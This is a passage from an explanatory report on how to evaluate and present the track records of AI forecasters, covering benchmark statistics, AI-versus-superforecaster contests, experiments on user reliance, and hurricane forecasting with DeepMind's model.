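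Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever happens. She does this by choosing each forecast to offset the calibration errors in her record.

In a simplified version of the method, she can report only multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, and she tallies how often events happened after she reported each figure. If a figure matches its tally, or she has never used it, she reports it. Otherwise, 0% must have been too low and 100% too high, so there must be two neighbouring figures, say 40% and 50%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. She picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the size of the past errors. If the event happens, it helps correct the tally at 50%, and if it doesn't, it helps correct the tally at 40%. Over time, her errors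 shrink to about the spacing between the figures.

The random choice is essential because an opponent who knew her forecast in advance could always make the opposite happen. A proper score would reveal her ignorance because it also depends on whether she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen.

### Comparing scores from different questions

Even a proper score depends on how predictable the questions are. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who knows that certain events have a 5% chance can expect 0.0475 on them but 0.25 on fair coin tosses. A less accurate forecaster who gives the 5% events a 15% chance can expect 0.0575, which is far better than the first forecaster's score on the coin tosses.

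The simplest solution is a head-to-head score, in which both forecasters answer the same questions and the organiser averages the differences. On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score −9.5.

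When forecasters have answered different questions, the organiser has to estimate how hard each question was and subtract that from their scores. ForecastBench measures the difficulty of market questions on its main leaderboard by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, as Dominus explains. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and their Brier score on those questions was 0.0830. The market's score was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173 (lower is better).

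ForecastBench then adds the average difficulty of all its market questions, which was 0.0769 that month, and converts the sum *B* to its Brier Index:

100 × (1 − √B)

On this index, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters scored 75.6. In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, rankings based on difficulty-adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on ordinary Brier scores.

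Index scores from different dates are not directly comparable. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they made no new forecasts, because the average difficulty of the pool had risen by more than a third. Cassi AI's system scored 76.6 in August. It led the superforecasters by one point, but comparing its score with their April score would suggest that it trailed by almost four.

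The adjustment is also imperfect. Dominus found that when the market's squared error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. Forecasters who happen to get hard questions therefore look better relative to the market. But Dominus estimated that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### How many questions a claim needs

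To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between two forecasters at the usual 5% significance level, an organiser needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / gap)²

independent questions. SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences, meaning one forecaster's squared error minus the other's on the same question. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The table uses the SD of 0.15 from earlier examples.

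| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. The best AI and the superforecasters were about 0.02 apart on ForecastBench's market questions in April 2026, and detecting even that gap would take more questions than a typical contest has.

Fewer questions are needed if the two forecasters usually give similar answers. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market implies an SD of only about 0.065, probably because the superforecasters had seen a market price before they forecast. At that SD, 83 questions are enough to detect a gap of 0.02. An organiser should therefore publish the SD or an interval along with the number of questions.

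The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. The day after the November 2026 elections, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported Brier scores on 16 races of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Alaska was still undecided, but Good Judgment calculated that its superforecasters would stay ahead whoever won there.

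Different results in other races could easily have changed the comparison. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%, and he won. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead of 0.015 would have shrunk to about 0.004. They also gave the winning Democrats in Kansas, Ohio and Michigan higher chances than the market did. A single national swing may have decided several of these races, so the 16 results provide less evidence than 16 independent ones would.

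#### The luck of the leader

A leaderboard adds another source of luck because readers look at the top of it. Suppose 20 bots are equally skilled and each one's measured score has a standard error of 0.02, roughly what 56 questions would give with an SD of 0.15. If their luck is independent, the best of the 20 will on average appear 0.037 better than it really is. Someone who tested only that bot's score would probably find a nearly significant lead where none exists. If the bots share errors, their scores will differ less by luck, but the leader's score will still overstate its skill on average.

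The remedy is to choose the leader on one set of questions and test it on another. Metaculus does this in FutureEval. It picks the ten bots that do best on questions only bots answer, then compares them with professional forecasters on separate questions.

Readers can also pick out a result by searching through subgroups. In the spring of 2026, the FutureEval bot team scored 3.47 points above the professionals on 21 numeric questions and 5.02 points below them on nine multiple-choice questions. Someone could report either figure alone, but Metaculus warns readers not to put much weight on them.

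### The ForecastBench parity report

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The superforecasters were ahead of the best system, from Cassi AI, but if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a lead at least that large about 41% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

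At the time of Harford's column, the superforecasters scored 68.9 on the overall index and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% probability to every outcome that happened would also score 68.9, so Harford points out that even the leaders are far from omniscient.

A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, because a small or noisy test also produces one. In Dominus's figures for market questions, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, 0.0047 better than the superforecasters'. Combining the two published intervals gives an approximate 95% range for the true difference, from 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour to 0.029 in Cassi's. The results are compatible with equality, but also with a gap as large as the one between humans and AI in April.

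To claim that two forecasters are equally good, an organiser should decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within it. If that gap is 0.01 and the SD is 0.15, two equally good forecasters would need about 2,400 shared questions to have an 80% chance of passing this test.

The institute acknowledged that its extrapolation from the 2024 human scores becomes less reliable with time. It also warned that the rankings could shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

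#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied a week later that the human side of the comparison was two years out of date. The human score comes from one exercise in July 2024, while AI systems keep improving. The objection is fair if the score is used to measure people in 2026, since leading human forecasters now use AI and may have improved.

Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had barely updated their forecasts and had worked largely alone, although earlier research had found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment believed that about eight superforecasters answered each question on average, compared with at least 16 on even its most basic commissions.

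A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute report made the opposite complaint. The human score is the median forecast of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member's, so comparing it with a single language model favours the humans. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which already combines several models. Neither objection makes the comparison invalid, but a customer needs to know whether the AI has matched one person, the median of eight people working separately, or a team that talks and updates its forecasts, because "superforecasters" can mean any of these.

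Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to dismiss. Market questions are supposed to test judgement, but the institute's examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system can do well on such questions largely by using sports and climate data, so its success on them is weaker evidence of how well it would forecast a coup or a new technology.

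Good Judgment cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 to show what AI still lacked. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations referred to market-based forecasts. Good Judgment said its superforecasters had consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve did cut rates.

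This evidence is thin. The US central bank makes about eight rate decisions a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% lowers the squared error by only 0.0064 if the event happens and raises it by about 0.15 if it doesn't. The extra confidence was justified only if the true chance of a cut was above 96%, and one cut isn't enough to establish that.

#### The promised new round

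As of early December, the institute does not appear to have published results from its planned autumn survey of superforecasters. When Alexander wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans, the ForecastBench evidence he linked to was still the July report. Until the new results appear, ForecastBench cannot show how AI compares with superforecasters working in 2026.

### Bots against professionals in the same season

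FutureEval avoids the old baseline by giving professionals and bots the same questions in the same season. In the table, a negative score means the bot team did worse than the professionals. The intervals for the first five seasons come from Metaculus, and the last is approximate, calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reported.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
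|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −6.6 to 6.1 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 57% instead of 70%. A score of −1.25 means a probability about 1% lower.

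The first four seasons show no clear trend. Metaculus notes that the bots' true score could have been about −15 throughout. The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to attribute to luck. The change from spring to summer 2026 was less than one point and could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

The summer score is nearer to zero than the spring score, but it is less precise, so it does not bring us any closer to proving parity. Weighting the two seasons by their precision gives a combined score of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1, so the professionals may still be slightly better. Metaculus likewise says people should not confuse the spring result with a tie.

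A different measure would have changed the spring verdict. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, which would happen less than one time in 100 if each side were equally likely to win each question. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the average scores were close. The average measures accuracy better because it reflects the size of each win.

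The team result also overstates how well a single bot performs, and a single bot is what most customers would buy. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot on the shared questions in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. Adding weak bots to a team doesn't help, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

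#### The Cup

The AI victory in the summer Metaculus Cup is compatible with these results. The Cup ranks individual entrants on about fifty questions, which is too few to separate forecasters of similar skill, so the winner is the luckiest of many good forecasters and possibly also the best. De Neufville reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, compared with 621 for the best human, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places.

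Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the ten best humans in the spring Cup were in the top ten midway through the summer one, which suggests that luck matters a lot in the rankings. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, compared such results to exhibition matches. Five places in the top ten are better evidence of AI's strength than first place, because they depend less on one entrant's luck.

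In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that Cup. A bot's win is only modest evidence that their forecast was too low, because events with a 15% chance do happen.

### The market price as a competitor

The comparisons so far have all been between AI and people. On questions that people bet on, users can also look up the market price for free. If an AI forecaster cannot improve on that price, its good Brier score may show only that it can look up the price too.

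Most of the ForecastBench entrants that Dominus tested did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. That is a demanding standard, because the price supplied with the question was ten days older. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older one. But most entries didn't beat the older price either. Submitting it unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher.

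ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. They typically scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which is lower than they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged. These models lack the search tools of the specialised systems, whose accuracy without a price is unknown. Still, the result shows that a model's score on market questions can come almost entirely from information the organiser gave it.

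ForecastBench gave the human forecasters the market price too, on all 90 of their market questions, and one superforecaster wrote in their reasoning that a price of 36% was "about right".

#### Who beat the price

Only two forecasters clearly beat the due-date price when each was tested separately. Cassi's system was ahead by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). Neither lead was significant after Dominus corrected for testing 527 forecasters.

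Dominus argues that testing these two without the correction is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system in July for already ranking above the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus then tested it on many of the same results. A fair test would use only questions that resolved after the July report.

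A system's forecasts can closely match the market price without being copied from it. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, but a good independent forecaster would agree with an accurate price most of the time. About half the questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where there is little room to disagree. Good Judgment is right that nobody has established how independently the top systems forecast.

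#### Worse than the price but still useful

An AI forecaster that is less accurate than the market price can still improve accuracy when the two are combined, as the Bridgewater system did. For someone who already knows the price, the more useful test is therefore whether adding the AI's forecast improves on the price alone.

The company Vaticinus ran a test of this kind in its June 2026 preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, it found that frontier models added almost no information to the market price, and that the amount did not increase with scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round with published human forecasts. The preprint concerns general-purpose frontier models, so it doesn't show that Cassi's specialised system adds nothing.

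A price baseline helps least on questions that have no reliable market price, which are the ones where a customer most needs a forecaster. No market offers the donor a reliable price on whether colds will be halved by 2040. The relevant record for her would cover questions that the AI answered without seeing a price or a crowd forecast. An organiser could provide that record by scoring those questions separately.

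### A sentence that fits the evidence

An accurate report of a contest should state who competed, on how many questions and over what period, as well as the gap and its uncertainty. For FutureEval's spring season, it could read:

> A team of ten leading bots scored 1.25 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions that resolved between January and May 2026 (95% interval: 4.87 below to 2.37 above). The bots were chosen by their performance on separate questions. Because the interval includes zero, the contest did not establish which team was better.

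For ForecastBench's market questions, it could read:

By August 2026, Cassi AI's system had an adjusted Brier score 0.005 better than that of superforecasters, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.020 worse to 0.029 better. The superforecasters had answered different questions in July 2024 and had seen market prices.

Published headlines were shorter and bolder. Astral Codex Ten announced that "The AI Superforecasters Are Here", although the article itself called the best humans and bots too close to tell apart. The Hindustan Times headline said that AI "now beats some of the best human forecasters". That is true of the Cup, where the winner finished above everyone else, but a human winner with the same luck would also have beaten them. Wilson's title began "Pros Beat Bots", describing a gap of 0.26 points. Without the second half, "Gap Remains Small", a reader might have concluded that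 the professionals had been shown to be better.

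## Presenting the record so that users act on it

An accurate report of an AI forecaster's record helps users only if it changes how much they rely on the system. Seeing outcomes can change their reliance, but few people can wait for them when questions take a long time to resolve. Several experiments have tested whether a short summary of accuracy can have the same effect.

### Accuracy figures that changed reliance

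Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,994 people the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later used. After making their own prediction, participants could switch to a model's. Some read that the model had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and others read nothing about its accuracy. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that differed in accuracy on the large data set but made identical predictions for the experiment's 40 cases. After 20 cases, a screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%.

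Before that screen appeared, people switched to the model's answer more often if they had read a figure of 90% or 95% than if they had read 60%, 70% or no figure. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4% after it. People who had read no figure behaved much like those who had read 60% or 70%, so a maker with a middling record may gain or lose little by publishing it.

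In another experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. Among people who saw it get 55%, whether they had first read that its accuracy was 60% or 90% no longer made a detectable difference. They had good reason to discount the 90% figure, which evidently did not apply to these cases. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right only about once in 17,000 tries. Seeing 80% is much weaker evidence against a claim of 90%, because a 90% accurate model gets 16 or fewer of 20 right about 13% of the time.

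In the first experiment, every group followed the model more after the feedback screen, even people who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw 80%. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves, since only 3.4% of them had matched its accuracy. This analysis was exploratory, and the explanation did not fit people who had read 90% and then saw 55%. Those among them who had done worse than the model did not clearly follow it more. The researchers still suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so that they learn how good they are at the task.

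In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each of the model's predictions. Some participants saw scores between 50% and 80%, and others saw scores between 80% and 100%. The table shows the effects after the feedback screen, in standard deviations.

| What the researchers raised | Effect on switching to the model's answer | Effect on belief that the model was right |
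|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy, from 55% to 95% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Stated accuracy, from 60% to 90% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Confidence in each prediction | No reliable effect | 0.56 |

Higher confidence made people rate the predictions as more likely to be right, but did not make them follow the model more. Showing a record may therefore protect users from an overconfident forecaster, although the gap in observed accuracy was wider than the gap in confidence. The researchers also warn that people may have relied too much on observed accuracy, which came from only 20 cases.

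### An accuracy figure that changed little

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), found that information about accuracy made no meaningful difference. The researchers showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces. For each, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of first and final probabilities.

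About half the participants read that the AI was right roughly 76% of the time, which was better than most people but worse than the best. They also read who had built it, and each recommendation came with figures on how often the AI recognised people over and under 21. The rest were told nothing about the AI.

Both groups revised their answers in the same way. They hardly moved when the AI confirmed a strong opinion. They moved about 8 percentage points towards the AI's answer when it contradicted a mild opinion, and 20 to 29 points when it contradicted an opinion they were nearly certain of. Across all cases, they moved 7 points on average and left their answer unchanged 79% of the time.

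The accuracy information did not meaningfully change how much people updated their answers or make their final answers significantly more accurate. Across both groups, 61.8% of first answers and 66.2% of final answers were on the right side of 50%. The AI was right in 76.3% of cases, so always adopting its answer would have beaten 91% of the participants.

Bayes' rule shows how far the figures justified changing an estimate. The AI said "Over 21" for about 83% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21, so that recommendation multiplies the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.75. A participant at 45% should then move to 69%, a change of 24 points, if their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved only about 8 points. Those who started at 10% or below had an average estimate of 2.5%, which the rule would raise to 7%. They moved to 32% on average,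 probably because they knew that their near-certainty was unreliable.

The AI saw only the photograph, so it probably tended to misjudge the same faces as the participants. If it did, these benchmarks are upper limits.

#### Why the results differ

Yin and colleagues compared a high stated accuracy with a low one, whereas Kovach and colleagues compared giving people the AI's true accuracy, 76%, with giving them no figure. The 76% figure was not very different from what people already assumed. At the end, people who had not been given it guessed that the AI had been right 67% of the time, and people who had read it guessed 68%. Some of those who had read it had evidently forgotten it or did not believe it.

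Participants in the face experiment also never learned their own accuracy. Someone who reads that an AI is right 76% of the time has little reason to change her answer if she thinks she does equally well. Telling participants that the AI was better than most people did not solve this, perhaps because many of them thought they were better than most people too.

The figures shown with each recommendation were also hard to use. Participants needed to know how often each recommendation was right, which was 73% of the time for "Over 21" and 80% for "Under 21". The screen instead showed the share of people over 21 whom the AI correctly identified (83%) and the same share for people under 21 (70%). Participants who had seen these figures estimated that the AI was right 71% of the time when it said "Over 21" and 62% when it said "Under 21", so they ranked the two in the wrong order. People without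 the figures made the same mistake, so the display did not cause it, but it did not correct it. An AI forecaster's record should show how often events happened when it gave them an 80% chance, rather than what share of the events that happened it had predicted.

More detail does not necessarily help. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five experiments in which people generally followed an algorithm's advice more than identical advice from a person. Showing the algorithm's prediction errors as an overall figure did not reduce this preference, but showing them in a more elaborate format did. The researchers suspect that the elaborate format took too much mental effort.

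### A record card

The card below applies these findings to Larkspur 2.1, an invented AI forecaster. Each line shows Larkspur's Brier score beside that of a simple rule or the user, and a lead is how much lower Larkspur's score is. The 95% intervals assume that the questions are unrelated and that the standard deviation is 0.15, as in earlier examples.

| Line | Larkspur 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Scope | All 400 yes-or-no questions set from March to August 2026; same version throughout; none skipped |
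| Overall Brier score | 0.150, against 0.200 for past frequencies; lead 0.050 (0.035 to 0.065) |
| Elections (100 questions) | 0.120 against 0.200; lead 0.080 (0.051 to 0.109) |
| Economy (200 questions) | 0.140 against 0.195; lead 0.055 (0.034 to 0.076) |
| Armed conflict (100 questions) | 0.200 against 0.210; lead 0.010 (−0.019 to 0.039) |
| Misses to expect | Of 90 forecasts near 80%, 70 came true and 20 did not |
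| Larkspur and you (30 questions) | 0.160 against your 0.210; lead 0.050 (−0.004 to 0.104) |
| Resolved this month | Rail strike: Larkspur gave 70%, you gave 50%, and it happened |

The user can learn from the scope line whether the record comes from the version she is using and whether the maker could have left out hard questions.

The overall score needs a comparison because few people know whether 0.150 is good. One simple comparison is the score of a rule that predicts each event from how often similar events have happened before. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that an overall figure can change how much people rely on an AI, but they did not test whether adding a baseline's score works better than showing the figure alone. Kovach and colleagues' vague comparison with "most humans" had no visible effect.

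The next three lines matter most to someone with a particular question. Larkspur has a clear lead on elections, but on armed conflict it may be no better than the simple rule. A user who saw only the overall score would rely on Larkspur too much for a question about a war. None of these studies tested whether people use a breakdown by topic, and the results of You and colleagues are a reason to keep it to a few categories.

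The intervals and question counts show how much of a lead could be luck. Yin's and Rechkemmer's teams both recommend showing people the uncertainty in small samples, but neither tested a way to do it.

The line on misses warns the user before the first miss. If Larkspur gives 80% to an event that then doesn't happen, she will already know that about two in nine such events don't. Results from You and colleagues suggest that publishing an overall error figure does not put people off. It is less clear whether a warning prevents algorithm aversion after a miss.

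The comparison with the user's own forecasts has the most experimental support, though some of that evidence is exploratory. The comparison works only if she records a forecast before seeing Larkspur's. Thirty questions are too few to be sure that Larkspur forecasts better than she does, so she should also consider the longer record above.

The last line gives the outcome of a question the user may have forgotten. Jones and colleagues showed how much people need such feedback, but their participants received it within minutes, so the effect of a notice months later is untested. The notice should appear with the rest of the record, because users could otherwise give one recent result more weight than 400 older ones.

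### Letting users adjust the forecast

Telling people an algorithm's typical error may not be enough to make them use the algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to forecast 20 high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Everyone first read that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use either the model's forecasts or their own, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule half of its forecasts.

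People who could adjust a model's forecasts were more accurate and earned larger bonuses than those who had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, because more of them used the model. In a later study, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who could adjust a model kept more confidence in it after seeing it make mistakes.

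People who are allowed to adjust an algorithm's forecasts often make them worse. Participants who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed it by 4.7 on average, while those who could use the model however they liked ended up 8.2 percentiles away from it. In the last of the four studies, limited adjustments led to better long-term accuracy than unlimited ones.

If the AI is well calibrated and the user has no extra information, changing a probability adds the usual Brier penalty for poor calibration, which is the square of the change. A change of 5 percentage points adds 0.0025, a twentieth of Larkspur's overall lead, but a change of 20 points adds 0.04, most of that lead. A service could therefore let users change its forecasts by up to 5 points. It should score the original and adjusted forecasts separately, since some users know things the AI has missed, and their record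 would show it.

The limit protects a good forecaster's accuracy, but it would also stop users from correcting a bad one. Users should be free to ignore a system that has not yet beaten a simple baseline.

### How hurricane forecasters came to use an AI model

Every year, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center see how accurate their own forecasts were, along with those of the models they consult. The center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares the forecasts with its best reconstruction of what each storm did.

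*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines track error as the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's center. Because some seasons are harder to forecast than others, the forecasting center compares each forecast with a baseline model that uses the storm's current motion and the history of past storms, but no data on the present atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's. The forecasting center compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, and leaves out any model that was available less than two-thirds of the time.

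In 2025 the center used AI weather models in its live forecasting for the first time. These models learn patterns from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. The table shows average track errors that year, in nautical miles, for the center's official forecast and Google DeepMind's model. The last column gives the number of forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

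| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Pacific, official | Pacific, DeepMind | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 170 and 157 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 135 and 116 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 103 and 87 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 78 and 66 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 59 and 49 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's lead in Atlantic forecasts up to 72 hours ahead as slight. At 48 hours, its error was 16% smaller than the official forecast's, but its skill was only four points higher, at 78% against 74%. The gap in skill is smaller because skill is measured against a baseline, whose error was 191 miles. The same lead can look substantial or slight depending on the measure, so a record card should give the errors as well as the skill.

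DeepMind's advantage did not extend to wind speed, where its forecasts were about as good as the official ones in the Atlantic and worse at every range in the eastern Pacific. The European weather centre's AI model was more uneven. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes it as excellent on track in 2025 but without any skill on intensity. A single overall score for that model would have misled users about both its track and its intensity forecasts.

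The record also puts a maker's claim in context. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning. The gain over the official track forecasts of 2025 was about 20 hours for four-day forecasts in the eastern Pacific and about 9 hours for three-day forecasts in the Atlantic. There was no gain for five-day forecasts in the Atlantic.

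#### Testing before relying

The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes how the center's forecasters adopted the new models. The center worked with DeepMind on the model and tested AI tools with its partners before using them for operational decisions. As forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season, they began to use the new models alongside their existing ones. Hogsett says the AI and traditional models make different types of errors. A second forecaster is valuable in Bates and Granger's formula for the same reason.

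He also warns against judging a model by one storm. The AI models did very well on Hurricane Melissa, but traditional models did better on other storms. The same caution applies to the table, because its 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts come from far fewer storms.

Hogsett tells the public to follow the official forecast because verification shows it to be more skilful than any individual model. That was broadly true in the center's three-year comparison, which did not include the new DeepMind model, but not for most track forecasts in 2025. The official forecasters could consult DeepMind's forecast before issuing theirs, so with hindsight they should have given it more weight in their track forecasts. But at the time the model had no record at the center from a previous season, and a cautious forecaster would not have given it that weight.

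#### Accuracy and consistency in 2026

The model's lead grew in 2026. In figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% below the official ones at five days (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). It only matched the official forecast on intensity, where the best performer was HCCA. HCCA is an automated combination of models that weights each one by its past performance and corrects its biases, which other users have to do by judgement.

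The center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials cannot order and cancel an evacuation every six hours. The remaining gap in track accuracy therefore does not prove that forecasters distrust the AI. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii had the smallest errors overall but jumped around, while the official track moved gradually east. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. Makers of political forecasters could add a line to a record card showing how much a forecast typically changes from one day to the next.

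In October, DeepMind's model correctly forecast from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes Atlantic activity that year as below normal, so the season added relatively little evidence from the Atlantic. The center published its full report on 2025 the following March, and an official assessment of 2026 will probably take as long.

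#### What political forecasting lacks

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center are unusually well placed to match their reliance on a model to its accuracy. They can check a five-day forecast after five days, and they each see hundreds in a season. The center scores every model by the same published rules and is separate from the company that made the AI. It also scores its own forecasts, but it publishes the results even when they are unflattering. In 2025, for example, its 48-hour track error in the Atlantic was 53.4 miles, narrowly missing its official target of 52. Anyone can download the individual errors back to 1970 from the center's *Forecast Verification* page.

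The public also sees part of this record, the typical size of past track errors, on each forecast map. The cone on the center's maps consists of circles large enough to contain two-thirds of the official track errors from the previous five years. In 2026 the Atlantic circles had a radius of 62 nautical miles for two-day forecasts and 200 for five-day forecasts.

The case does not prove that verification alone persuaded the forecasters. They are trained to compare models, and they had worked with the model's developers. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's engineers collaborated closely with scientists at the center and at Colorado State University. A donor who consults an AI once has neither that training nor that contact with the developers.

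Unlike storm forecasting, political forecasting has no agency that scores every important forecaster on the same questions. Elections and wars are rarer and less alike than six-hourly storm positions, and many political forecasts take years to resolve. Contest organisers can't shorten that wait, but they could still copy storm forecasting by comparing forecasters with a simple baseline and with each other on the same questions, and by testing each new system before anyone relies on it.
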